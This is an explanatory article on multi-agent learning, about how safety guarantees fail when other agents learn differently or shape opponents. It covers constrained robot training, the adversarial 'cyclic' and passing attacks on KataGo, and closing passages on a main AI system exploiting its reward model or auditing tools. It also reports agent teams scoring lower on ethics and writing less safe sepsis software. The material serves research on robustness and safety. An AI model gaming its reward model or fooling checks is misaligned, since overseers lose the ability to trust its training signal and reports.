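# When safety guarantees break because other agents learn differently or shape opponents

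## How a safety guarantee can depend on the way other agents learn

Multi-agent learning is the part of machine learning and game theory that studies how agents learn from experience while other agents do the same. An agent may be a small program that sets prices, a program that plays Go, or a language model that carries out tasks with little supervision. An agent's learning rule, or update rule, is the procedure it uses to change its behaviour in response to experience.

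People who build learning agents want guarantees that training will settle down, that a limit on some harm will hold, that nobody will exploit the agent, and that rival sellers will keep competing. Researchers have proved or tested many of these guarantees by assuming something about the other agents, usually that they learn by the same rule. These are conditional guarantees. Even if the proof is correct, the guarantee can fail once a single agent learns differently or takes into account what the others will learn from its actions. An unconditional guarantee holds whatever the other agents do, but it tends to be much weaker.

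### Repeated games and naive learners

The simplest setting is a repeated game, in which players face the same small decision again and again, see what everyone did after each round, and try to earn the highest average payoff they can. *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems* (Powers, Shoham and Vu, 2007) defines a strategy as a rule that takes the whole history so far and returns a probability for each available action. A strategy is stationary if it ignores the history and uses the same probabilities in every round.

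In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the best known of these games, two players each choose to cooperate or defect in every round. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. A player therefore gets one more point in a round by defecting, whatever the other player does, but two defectors each get a third of what two cooperators get.

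Now let a program learn to play. Its policy, the part that picks actions, has a single adjustable number, or parameter: the probability *p* of cooperating. The opponent cooperates with probability *q*. With the payoffs above, the program's expected payoff per round comes to

1 − *p* + 3*q*.

A gradient update calculates how a small change in the parameter would affect the payoff, then moves the parameter a small step in the direction that raises it. Here the slope in *p* is −1 for any value of *q*. With steps of 0.01, two programs that both start at a value of 0.5 and follow this rule reach pure defection after fifty updates. Each update raises a player's own payoff by 0.01 and lowers the other's by 0.03, so both payoffs fall from 2 to 1. A neural network has millions of parameters, but it is updated in the same way.

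*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) defines a naive learner as an agent that improves its own payoff while treating the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games* (Singh, Kearns and Mansour, 2013; first presented in 2000) proves that if two such learners play a game with two actions each and follow the gradient in very small steps, their average payoffs converge to those of a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The only Nash equilibrium in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

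In that case, the best action stays the same while the opponent learns, but in matching pennies it changes. Each player shows one side of a coin, and the matcher wins a point from the opponent if the sides match and loses a point if they differ. The matcher should lean towards heads when the opponent favours heads, the opponent should then lean towards tails, and the matcher should follow. Singh and colleagues showed that the two strategies can circle around fifty-fifty forever, with only the average payoffs converging. Bowling and Veloso (2002), in *Multiagent learning using a variable learning rate*, describe the difficulty as learning a "moving target". A naive learner adapts to the opponent it has just played, but that opponent has changed by the next round.

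A policy that remembers the previous round can do better than constant defection. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, earns 3 a round against itself. Foerster and colleagues gave naive learners this much memory, with payoffs on a different scale, and found that from random starting points they still learned to defect "with high probability". This is probably only a tendency. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that two agents using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's long-run value, can under stated conditions move from constant defection to a cooperative policy called Pavlov (repeat a move after a high payoff, change it after a low one). The proof requires self-play, meaning that both agents use the same learning rule. In simulations without that assumption, cooperation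 still appears most of the time, but nobody has proved the result for that case.

### Three kinds of guarantee

Some guarantees hold against any opponent, however it learns. A player's security level is the highest average payoff it can guarantee on its own. Each of its strategies has a worst-case payoff, and the security level is the highest of these. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst case is that the opponent defects (*q* = 0). The player's payoff is then 1 − *p*, so it does best to defect too (*p* = 0), and its security level is 1. In matching pennies, the security level is 0, which a player can guarantee by tossing a fair coin.

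The early criteria for multi-agent learning mostly concerned properties other than safety. Bowling and Veloso proposed two requirements, which they called convergence and rationality. Convergence means that the learner settles on a stationary strategy. They proved this in self-play for games with two players and two actions, using a rule that takes small steps when the learner is winning and large ones when it is losing. Rationality is a guarantee against a stated class of opponents, those that eventually become stationary. The learner should end up with a best response to them.

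Conitzer and Sandholm's *AWESOME* ("Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium") extended both properties to repeated games with any finite number of players and actions. The algorithm computes a Nash equilibrium before play starts and begins by playing its part in it. After each block of rounds, it compares the frequency of everyone's actions with that equilibrium. If they are too far apart, it picks an action at random and afterwards switches whenever another action would have done clearly better against what the others just played. If the frequencies drift from one block to the next, it discards its history and restarts. The blocks grow longer and the tolerances tighter, so that chance fluctuations cause fewer restarts over time.

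The proof for self-play requires every copy to compute the same equilibrium. As Conitzer and Sandholm say, this is a natural assumption, since the copies share an algorithm. But the theorem would not cover two firms that wrote their own versions with different equilibrium solvers, or a single opponent that keeps adapting by some other rule.

Powers and colleagues made the complaint general. They observed that the earlier pair of criteria places no requirements on the learner's behaviour if even one opponent is non-stationary, or if the opponents are a mixture of stationary players and copies of the learner. A clever opponent can then exploit the learner. As an example, they could point to the matching-pennies player that Chang and Kaelbling built in *Playing is believing*. It uses its opponent's past moves to estimate the opponent's current policy and how fast that policy changes. It plays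 a decoy strategy, waits while the opponent drifts towards the best reply, then switches at once to whatever beats that reply, while the opponent can only adjust in small steps.

Chang and Kaelbling tried this against a learner designed by Bowling and Veloso, which converges to equilibrium when it plays another learner of the same design. This convergence has been proved for a restricted version of the learner, and experiments suggest that it holds beyond that version. Chang and Kaelbling's player won an average of 0.08 points a round, where the theoretical maximum with full knowledge of the opponent is one sixth of a point. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, the learner averaged 0.08 points below the security level it could have guaranteed by choosing its moves with a coin flip. The convergence result still held, but it covers only self-play, so it did not prevent this loss.

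A shaper is an agent that chooses its behaviour to influence how another agent learns. *Cooperative Agents*, a teaching unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, explains the idea as finding the best response to an opponent's learning algorithm instead of its current policy. Later shapers do this by anticipating the opponent's next update.

Powers and Shoham, in *New Criteria and a New Algorithm for Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, asked for all three kinds of guarantee at once, each with high probability and within a reasonable number of rounds:

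- *Targeted optimality*: against a class of opponents that the designer names in advance, the learner earns nearly what a best response would earn.
- *Compatibility*: in self-play, it earns nearly as much as in the least favourable Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everyone.
- *Safety*: against any opponent whatever, it earns at least its security level, less a small margin.

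They credit the game theorists Fudenberg and Levine with an earlier requirement of the same name. Their algorithm meets the safety criterion by tracking its average payoff and reverting to the security strategy whenever that average drops too low. In a tournament of 200,000-round matches over a large library of games, it earned more than the rival algorithms against every opponent except itself.

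Two of these guarantees also have a price that is easy to miss. Suppose a designer names stationary opponents as the target class and stops there. Against any stationary opponent in the prisoner's dilemma the best response is to defect, so the learner always defects, and against tit-for-tat it collects 1 a round where steady cooperation would bring 3. (Algorithms with low regret, a measure of how much better the best single action would have done in hindsight, have the same fault.)

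The safety criterion has a weakness that shows up in the game of Chicken. Two players each choose to dare or to yield. If both dare, both get 0, and if both yield, both get 2. If only one dares, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1. Yielding guarantees a player at least 1, which is its security level. Powers and colleagues point out that an opponent who knows the player insists on its security level can therefore dare in every round and get 4 each time, while the player gets only the guaranteed 1.

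### What "safety" covers

Powers and Shoham use "safety" to mean a guaranteed minimum payoff for the learner itself. The word also has broader meanings, and an arrangement can be safe in one sense and unsafe in another.

Engineers who train robots or vehicles often use "safety" to mean constraint satisfaction, such as keeping collisions below a stated rate or the load on a shared power line below its limit. Whether one agent stays within such a limit can depend on what all the others learn to do. Safety can also mean protection from exploitation, which a guaranteed minimum payoff provides only in part. In Chicken, a player who yields secures that minimum but can still be exploited by an opponent who doesn't yield.

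Cooperation between players can harm people outside the game. Two shops in a price war, for example, are in a prisoner's dilemma where "cooperating" means that both charge high prices. If their pricing programs learn to cooperate, each shop earns a payoff of 3 and customers pay more. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* therefore treats this outcome as collusion, although much of the literature on the same game counts it as a success. A guarantee written in terms of the players' payoffs does not distinguish collusion from successful cooperation, because it leaves out the effect on customers.

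### Whether aligning each system is enough

An AI system is usually called aligned if it acts as its developers and users intend. In the post *Why multi-agent safety is important*, Akbir argues that aligning every system separately would still leave further problems. The argument assumes that capabilities will grow over months or years, that systems will keep learning after release, and that many systems of similar ability will operate side by side. Developers could not then test a system before release against all the behaviour it will meet.

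Akbir describes two ways this goes wrong. A nearly aligned system may imitate a more successful neighbour, such as one that produces more energy and damages the environment, and the two may drift further from alignment as they copy each other. Or the systems may fall into mutual defection, which is hard for gradient learners to leave, with humans as bystanders. Akbir sees shaping as a possible remedy, but so far it requires knowing the opponent's parameters or learning approach. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, reaches a similar conclusion from the more general claim that alignment does not usually compose, so aligned parts may make up a harmful whole.

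Even if most of this is right, the best reason for doubt is that people and firms with conflicting aims already get into arms races and price wars, and they have contracts, courts and regulators to get them out. AI systems that faithfully serve those people and firms would inherit the same conflicts and could use the same remedies. On this view, the remaining problem is real but not new, and work on human institutions would do more good than a separate science of interacting AI systems.

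Recent experiments give some support to both sides. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams of language-model agents with the same models working alone on ten consulting tasks and two software tasks. On average, the teams did better on business goals and worse on ethics. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, teams scored 2.92 points lower on a seven-point ethics scale, or 2.27 points lower excluding cases where a model refused the job.

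*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined why teams of agents can produce less safe software than a single agent. In one task, a manager agent and eight programmer agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' software than for software written by a single agent, although on another task the same model had the smallest gap of the five tested. Agents in teams kept to their assigned pieces and did not act on the overall danger. Naming one agent as safety lead and having the manager write a safety specification reliably helped, but having the agents review each other's work did not.

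A hospital administrator would recognise the remedy of appointing a safety lead, which gives the doubters some support. But the agents in these teams shared a goal, and the experiments did not depend on how any of them learned from the others. Appointing a safety lead also requires someone with authority over the whole team. Two competing firms whose agents learn from each other have no common manager to do this, and they may not know each other's learning rules.

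## Training under safety constraints when one agent ignores the shared update rule

An agent can break a conditional guarantee even when it shares the other agents' goal. Suppose five robots work towards the same goal in one warehouse. Four use the same training program, but the fifth comes from another supplier and uses a different update rule.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A common way to make it safer is to measure harm separately from reward, using a number called a cost. At every step, the cost might be 1 if a robot comes too close to a wall and 0 otherwise. The agent has to maximise expected reward while keeping expected total cost under a limit. In constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this in a shared environment, each with its own limits.

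One agent's actions may raise another's costs only after a delay. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that runs a red light. Nobody else may be in danger at that moment, but the traffic it causes can lead to accidents later. In the paper's model, an agent's cost at each step depends only on the current situation and its own action, so other agents affect its total cost by changing the situations it meets later.

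### How MACPO keeps a team within its limits

Gu and colleagues' algorithm is called MACPO, after the initials of their paper's title. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists it as the first safe multi-agent algorithm that needs no model of its environment, and notes that it takes a lot of computation. All the agents share one reward. Each step into the future multiplies a cost's weight by γ, a number below 1, so a cost two steps ahead has γ² times the weight of a cost now.

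The agents estimate the effect of a new policy from experience they gathered with the old one, so the estimate is only reliable if the policy changes little. MACPO therefore gives each agent a trust region, which limits how much its policy may change in one update. MACPO measures this change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical policies and grows as they differ more. If a robot goes first at a blind corner half of the time, changing that to 50.7% gives a divergence of about 0.0001, while changing it to 35% gives about 0.05.

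Gu and colleagues proved that after an update, the expected total cost of any one agent satisfies

new cost ≤ old cost + *L* + ν(*D*₁ + *D*₂ + … + *D*ₙ), where ν = 4γ·max|*A*| / (1 − γ)².

Here *L* is the estimated change in cost from the agent's own new policy, assuming the agent meets the same situations as often as before. *D*₁ is the largest divergence between the first agent's old and new policies in any situation, and so on for all *n* agents. The advantage, *A*, is how much a single action raises or lowers the agent's expected cost compared with its usual behaviour, and max|*A*| is its largest absolute value.

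The sum allows for the error in *L*. When any agent changes its policy, some situations become more common and others less, so the sum has to include all *n* agents. Even if an agent keeps its own policy, the bound on its cost rises when the others change theirs.

To keep the sum small, the agents update in turn, in a random order. The first agent works out how far each of the others is below its cost limit and divides each gap by ν. The smallest result is the most policy change allowed for the whole team. The agent picks the best policy that stays within both that amount and its own cost limit. Each later agent subtracts the change already used by those before it, then picks its policy in the same way. Gu and colleagues proved that if the agents start within their limits and all follow this procedure, the team's expected reward never falls and every limit holds after every update.

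### When one agent takes a larger step

With γ = 0.9 and max|*A*| = 1, ν is 360. Suppose one of the warehouse robots has a cost limit of 1 and a current expected cost of 0.82, and that *L* is zero. Dividing the gap of 0.18 by 360 gives a budget of 0.0005 for the whole team. If each of the five robots moves by 0.0001, they use up the budget exactly, and the bound rises by 0.18 to the limit.

If the fifth robot moves by 0.05 while the others move by 0.0001 each, the bound rises by 360 × 0.0504, or about 18. When the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 10 whatever the robots do, so a bound above 18 is useless.

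The other four robots cannot restore the guarantee by making smaller policy changes in the same round. The fifth robot has used a hundred times the team's divergence budget, which leaves a negative amount for the rest, but a robot's divergence cannot go below zero, even if its policy stays the same. To detect the problem, the four would also need to know the fifth robot's old and new policies.

An outsider does less damage if its policy changes slowly. If it ignores costs but its policy never diverges by more than 0.0001 in an update, the other robots' bounds still hold for that update, because the change fits within the divergence budget. Its own cost limit is unprotected, though, and each of its updates can bring the others closer to their limits, until they have no room left to update.

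The theorem no longer rules out a violation, but that does not necessarily mean the warehouse has become unsafe. The divergence measures how far a policy moved, not whether it moved towards danger. A robot that used to go first at the blind corner 50% of the time and now does so 35% of the time has probably made collisions rarer, yet its policy has moved by 0.05 and the bound has risen by 18. A change from 50% to 65% would have raised the bound by the same amount, but might have made collisions more common. The formula also uses the largest change in any situation, even one that hardly ever comes up.

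In practice, even a team that complies cannot rely on the bound. Gu and colleagues used γ = 0.99 in their experiments, which makes ν 39,600 if max|*A*| is again 1. In one set of tasks the cost limit was 0.2. Even starting from zero cost, the bound would then allow the whole team a total divergence of only about 0.000005 per update. The program capped each agent's divergence at 0.0065, about 1,300 times as much. It applied this cap to the average divergence because computing the largest would mean checking every situation. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) lists sampling error and approximations among the reasons MACPO's updates to real neural networks do not guarantee that every run stays within its limits.

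So the theorem covers an idealised procedure, and any confidence in the working program has to come from tests.

### What the tests covered

Gu and colleagues built simulated robots in which different agents control different parts of the body. In one task, a many-legged "ant" walks down a corridor and incurs a cost of 1 whenever it comes within 1.8 metres of a wall or topples over. In another, a running robot must avoid moving bombs. They compared MACPO with three algorithms that ignore costs and with MAPPO-Lagrangian, a simpler method of their own that subtracts a penalty for costs from the reward and adjusts the size of the penalty as it learns.

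Over five random seeds per task, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian reduced safety costs to zero or nearly zero, even when they started from unsafe policies. The other three algorithms went well over the limits. One of those three, HAPPO, had the highest reward on every task, so the safer algorithms gave up some reward.

These are good results for teams that share an algorithm and a reward. But Gu and colleagues reported no run in which one agent learned by a different rule, so we don't know from their experiments how such an agent would affect the costs.

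*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) comes closest to testing safe training when one agent ignores the shared update rule. Zhu, Jiang and Kong added random noise to one agent's observations in teams of six that had finished training on a robotic-hand task. That agent kept its trained policy but no longer behaved as its teammates had learned to expect. The MACPO team's average cost rose from 66.1 to 95.8 per episode, while its reward fell by only about 2%. With noise on three agents, the cost was 128.8. The MAPPO-Lagrangian team's cost stayed at zero throughout.

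The costs varied a lot between episodes, with a standard deviation of about 30, so the rise in average cost from a single noisy agent is less certain than it looks. The MACPO team also had a substantial cost before any noise was added. Still, MACPO's stricter enforcement of its limits during training did not make the trained team more robust. Most of the change caused by the noise did not show up in the reward.

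### Guarantees that allow for outsiders

Some recent work doesn't require all agents to follow the same update rule. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a general trade-off in safe learning, in which strong enforcement usually requires detailed knowledge of the system and can make agents overcautious, while methods that rely more on learning give weaker guarantees. Allowing for agents that don't follow the shared rule tends to make this trade-off worse.

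*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example of how an unconditional safety guarantee can reduce a team's performance. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and the only unsafe outcome is that both choose 1. The team does best if the first agent chooses 1 and the second chooses 0. But if each agent has to be safe whatever the other does, neither can ever choose 1. Both must choose 0, and the team loses its best outcome even though that outcome is safe.

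One remedy is a contract between agents that each have a shield, a filter that blocks forbidden actions before the agent can take them. The contract guarantees what each shield will block. If the second agent's shield always blocks action 1, the first agent's shield can allow it. A computer checks all the guarantees together in advance, using a finite model of the environment that has to be accurate. The agents can then learn by any rule, since the shields still filter their actions. This solves the problem of the different learning rule only if every agent has a shield, because a robot from a supplier that never agreed to the contract could still choose action 1.

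Pedestrians and human drivers will not run shields, so *Distributed Safety Critical Control among Uncontrollable Agents Using Reconstructed Control Barrier Functions* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the robots responsible for their share of the safety constraint. The constraint uses a number that stays positive while the agents are safe, such as the distance between two vehicles minus the minimum safe distance. The controller limits how fast this number may fall as it gets close to zero. Earlier methods divided responsibility for meeting that limit among all the agents, which fails if one of them is a pedestrian who doesn't follow the controller. In the new method, the robots estimate every agent's position and movement and compensate for whatever the pedestrian does.

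The proof requires a communication network connecting the robots, and at least one robot must be able to observe each outsider. There must be a limit on how hard any agent, including an outsider, can accelerate or steer. Every robot must know the safety function and its current value, and the system must start out safe. Most of these conditions seem reasonable in a warehouse with good sensors, but a safety function is much harder to write down for harms less tangible than a collision.

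Another approach is to train against a worst-case outsider. In *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026) have the learner build a model of its environment and choose both its own policy and that of an adversary who tries to lower its reward and make it exceed its safety limit. They prove that the total violation grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it grew with the square root of that number, for example, it would be 10 after 100 episodes and 100 after 10,000, so the average per episode would fall from 0.1 to 0.01 but never reach zero. This guarantee is weaker than MACPO's theorem, which allows no violations.

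The proof assumes that the environment responds smoothly to actions and that the model's estimates of its own uncertainty are right. It also counts violations against adversaries that the algorithm picked during training, but a real outsider picks its own behaviour. To see how the safety constraint affects reward, Ganguly and colleagues compared their method with an unconstrained version. The safe version earned slightly more reward in a pole-balancing task and less in a pendulum task, where the unconstrained version stayed in the unsafe range throughout.

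*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) deals with outsiders who react to the agent's own updates. Suppose a self-driving car predicts where pedestrians will walk. Its designers can use past runs to find a radius around the predicted path that contained the real path 90% of the time, and have the car stay outside it. This works as long as future pedestrians behave like past ones. But changing the radius changes how the car drives, and pedestrians will respond differently.

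*Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) repeats the measurement until the radius stops changing, and its guarantee applies from that point. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues wanted a guarantee that also holds in the rounds before then, so they add a margin to the radius to cover the largest shift in pedestrians' paths that the change of plan could cause. This requires a known limit on how strongly pedestrians react and a first radius that is already safe. The margin covers only changes that the car causes. If pedestrians learn something new between runs for other reasons, as the fifth warehouse robot might, the old measurements no longer apply.

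In a simulation with a car and a pedestrian, the radius settled at about 0.78 and kept its 90% coverage. When the researchers measured again each round without the margin, coverage fell to nearly zero in the early rounds before it recovered. A fixed radius of about 0.54 gave the car a more efficient route, but coverage again collapsed. Losing coverage does not necessarily mean a collision, because the simulated pedestrian steps away from the car, which makes the prediction wrong but may well prevent an accident.

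They also tested a drone flying among five others. It started with a very cautious radius of 8 metres, although 1.31 metres turned out to be enough in the first flights. Their rule mixes the two, with a weight of 0.6 on the old radius to allow for reactions:

(1.31 + 0.6 × 8) / 1.6 ≈ 3.82 metres.

After a few more rounds of 200 flights each, the radius had shrunk to about 1 metre and the drone's reward had risen from about 1.6 to 2.68. Caution lowered the reward at first, but by the end the reward was higher than under any of the three simpler methods.

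All four methods avoided every collision, including those that did not properly account for reactions. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other five drones, which had trained together on a single shared policy with the same aim of avoiding collisions. These drones hardly reacted to changes in the sixth drone's plan, so even the methods without a valid guarantee looked safe.

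## Go programs trained by self-play against opponents trained to beat them

The drones in that last test had trained only with one another. A self-play Go program likewise trains only against copies of itself, but in Go there is a theoretical reason to expect that to be enough preparation for other opponents.

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the players draw lots for who moves first, then both face the same game, and its value (what each earns on average if both play perfectly) is 0. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy earns at least the game's value on average against any opponent. If self-play reached equilibrium, it would therefore give an unconditional guarantee that no opponent could expect to win more than half their games against the program.

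Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to equilibrium. In one, each player keeps switching to the best reply to the average of its opponent's past play. A computer can work out that reply for every position of a small game, but Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. By 2026, the public training run of KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, had produced only about 4.7 billion rows of training data, each covering roughly one position.

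The guarantee depends on how a program answers every move an opponent might make, including bad ones. In self-play both sides avoid moves they rate as bad, so the program learns little about what happens after them. Training brings its play close to equilibrium only in positions it visits, or in positions similar enough for its neural network to judge correctly.

A program's exploitability is the best possible opponent's average score against it minus the game's value. Nobody can calculate this for Go, but any opponent that wins often gives a lower bound. One that wins 97% of its games scores an average of 0.97 − 0.03 = 0.94 per game, so the exploitability is at least 0.94 out of a possible 1.

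### An opponent trained against a frozen copy

KataGo's network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning. Before each move, the program uses the network to search ahead, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversarial policy, a strategy designed to make an opponent play badly, against KataGo. The adversary started with a random network and played against frozen copies of KataGo, which did not learn from the games. It trained only on its own moves because its task was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program in self-play uses its own network for both sides. It could query KataGo's network but not read its weights. Because a beginner would lose every game against the full program,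 the researchers started with early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones, with more search, as the adversary improved.

The first adversary won because KataGo passed too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, a few stray enemy stones can cost a player the points for an area that humans would consider safely won. Once KataGo passed, the adversary passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while this could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

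They repeated the attack on the patched program, and the new adversary found a weakness that was much harder to fix. It lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in the shape of a loop, then surrounds the group and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. With 600 visits a move, this "cyclic" adversary had the following results:

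| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | No | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. With ten million visits, it needs more than an hour per move on an expensive home computer. Search helps, but the last row covers only 50 games, so the true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

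Training the cyclic adversary took 14.0% of KataGo's training compute. The adversary beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, which indicates that it exploits a weakness in KataGo and that Wang and colleagues did not simply find a more efficient way to train a strong Go player. Because KataGo beats amateurs, the three form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some earlier research had suggested that such cycles become rarer in games like Go as the players get stronger.

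People can use the method too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of online games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The same player also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Others have since used loops to beat several other leading programs.

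### Three defences and the adversaries that beat them

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new network that used just 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, for about half as long as before, it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

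Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks from this programme of training on cyclic positions, along with two other defences. One was iterated adversarial training, in which an attacker and a version of KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other defence addressed a suspected weakness in KataGo's convolutional network, which combined information from neighbouring points, layer by layer. KataGo's developer suspected that the network had learned a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule failed on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. According to *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, the program is just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits.

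New adversaries beat all three:

| Defence | New adversary's method | Defender's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Cyclic positions, December 2023 network | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions, May 2024 network | Loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, last attacker in the series | Loop | 65,536 | 42% |
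| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | Loop | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, attacker trained separately | Loop | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. The rule matters so rarely in ordinary games that the network seems not to have learned when it does. Training this adversary took only 6% as much compute as training its victim.

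The nine rounds of training did make successful attacks require more compute. The separately trained attacker used less than 5% of the defender's compute, but it rarely won once the defender searched more deeply. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, reports the same pattern for a further attacker, which won 91.5% of games at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The last attacker in the series used 26% of the defender's compute and still won often when the defender searched deeply.

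All the attackers in the series used loops that differed in size, position and the stones inside. A human who can defend against one variant can defend against the others about as easily, but what the network learned from one variant did not reliably help it against the next. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, since a program that only plays an opponent of identical strength and reasoning has little incentive to explore. They haven't ruled out that a deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem.

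They suggest training against a larger and more varied set of attacks, or using methods that maintain a population of strategies. Both would take more computation. In the nine rounds, finding attacks already took 18 times as much compute as learning to defend against them.

### Where Go programs stood in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has changed a lot since those tests. According to its *Extra Networks* page for specially trained versions, work on blind spots continued through 2025, but neural networks in Go are still relatively weak with very large groups and capturing races. KataGo released stronger networks in March and April 2026 and has since introduced transformers of its own. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights" with the new design.

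That is encouraging, but nobody appears to have published a test in which newly trained adversaries attack a KataGo network from after May 2024. Tests with old attacks cannot show whether the current program is robust, so that remains unknown. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that mixing transformer and convolutional layers cut the success rate of the cyclic attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But the test used 24 existing games, and both networks it compared had learned from human games instead of self-play.

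Work outside Go gives a reason to test each defence against new adversaries. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compares 432 attackers, each trained with different settings, on six defences. Most of the strongest 5% against one defence were not among the strongest against another, so a defence can look good only because nobody has tuned an attack to it.

In July 2026 the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* describes this as the first human victory over KataGo, although people had beaten it years earlier by using loops. Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game Shin avoided fights and held on to his secure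 territory, so the result is probably better evidence of KataGo's ordinary strength than of its blind spots.

### A target that could not learn

KataGo played with a frozen network, which may seem unfair. A person who lost ten games in the same way would change something, and a program that kept training on its own losses probably would too. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of the defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the attacker it was training on. An attacker would have to keep spending resources to find new tricks against a program that kept learning. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that update during an attack as a possible repair, but they did not test one.

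A program that kept learning would still suffer the losses it learns from, and sometimes a single loss can do serious harm. Continued learning would also help little against an attacker who practises in private on a copy and uses the finished attack only once. It also gives opponents some influence over what the program learns. A frozen target is fairly realistic, since anyone can download KataGo and many AI systems run with fixed weights after release.

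Language models show a similar mix of progress and remaining weakness. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a model trained jointly with an attacker that wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The paper reports that three established attack methods that adapt to their target succeeded 45% to 62% of the time against the original model, and 7% to 25% of the time after joint training.

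### Helper models as targets

Some of the researchers behind the KataGo attack have argued that weaknesses of this kind threaten many plans for aligning advanced AI, because these plans use helper models to train or check a main system. One common helper is a reward model, a network that learns from past human judgements to predict how much people would approve of an answer. Training then changes the main system so that its answers score higher. If the reward model overrates some kind of bad answer, the main system may well learn to give it without any intention to deceive, much as the adversary learned to use the loops.

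The researchers rated several approaches by how able the main system would be to exploit the helper and how much incentive it would have:

| Approach | Ability | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI helps people judge work that is hard to check) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
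| Iterated amplification (copies of an imitator work together, and a new model learns from the result) | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

They call these ratings subjective, and the ratings are not based on measurements. They depend more on incentive than on ability. A system that learns by imitation only has to match its examples, so it gains little from fooling a helper, but its skill also stops at about the human level. An auditing tool gives no training signal, but some pressure to fool it can still arise if developers use its results to decide which training runs to continue.

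In some ways Go makes the problem look easier than it is. KataGo was far better than humans, its opponents had few legal moves, and all its training rewarded being hard to beat. A reward model has to judge a much wider range of inputs, and the main system may have relatively far more compute than the cyclic adversary, which needed 14% of KataGo's training compute. The rules of Go also settle who won, whereas somebody has to notice when a reward model gives a bad answer a high score.

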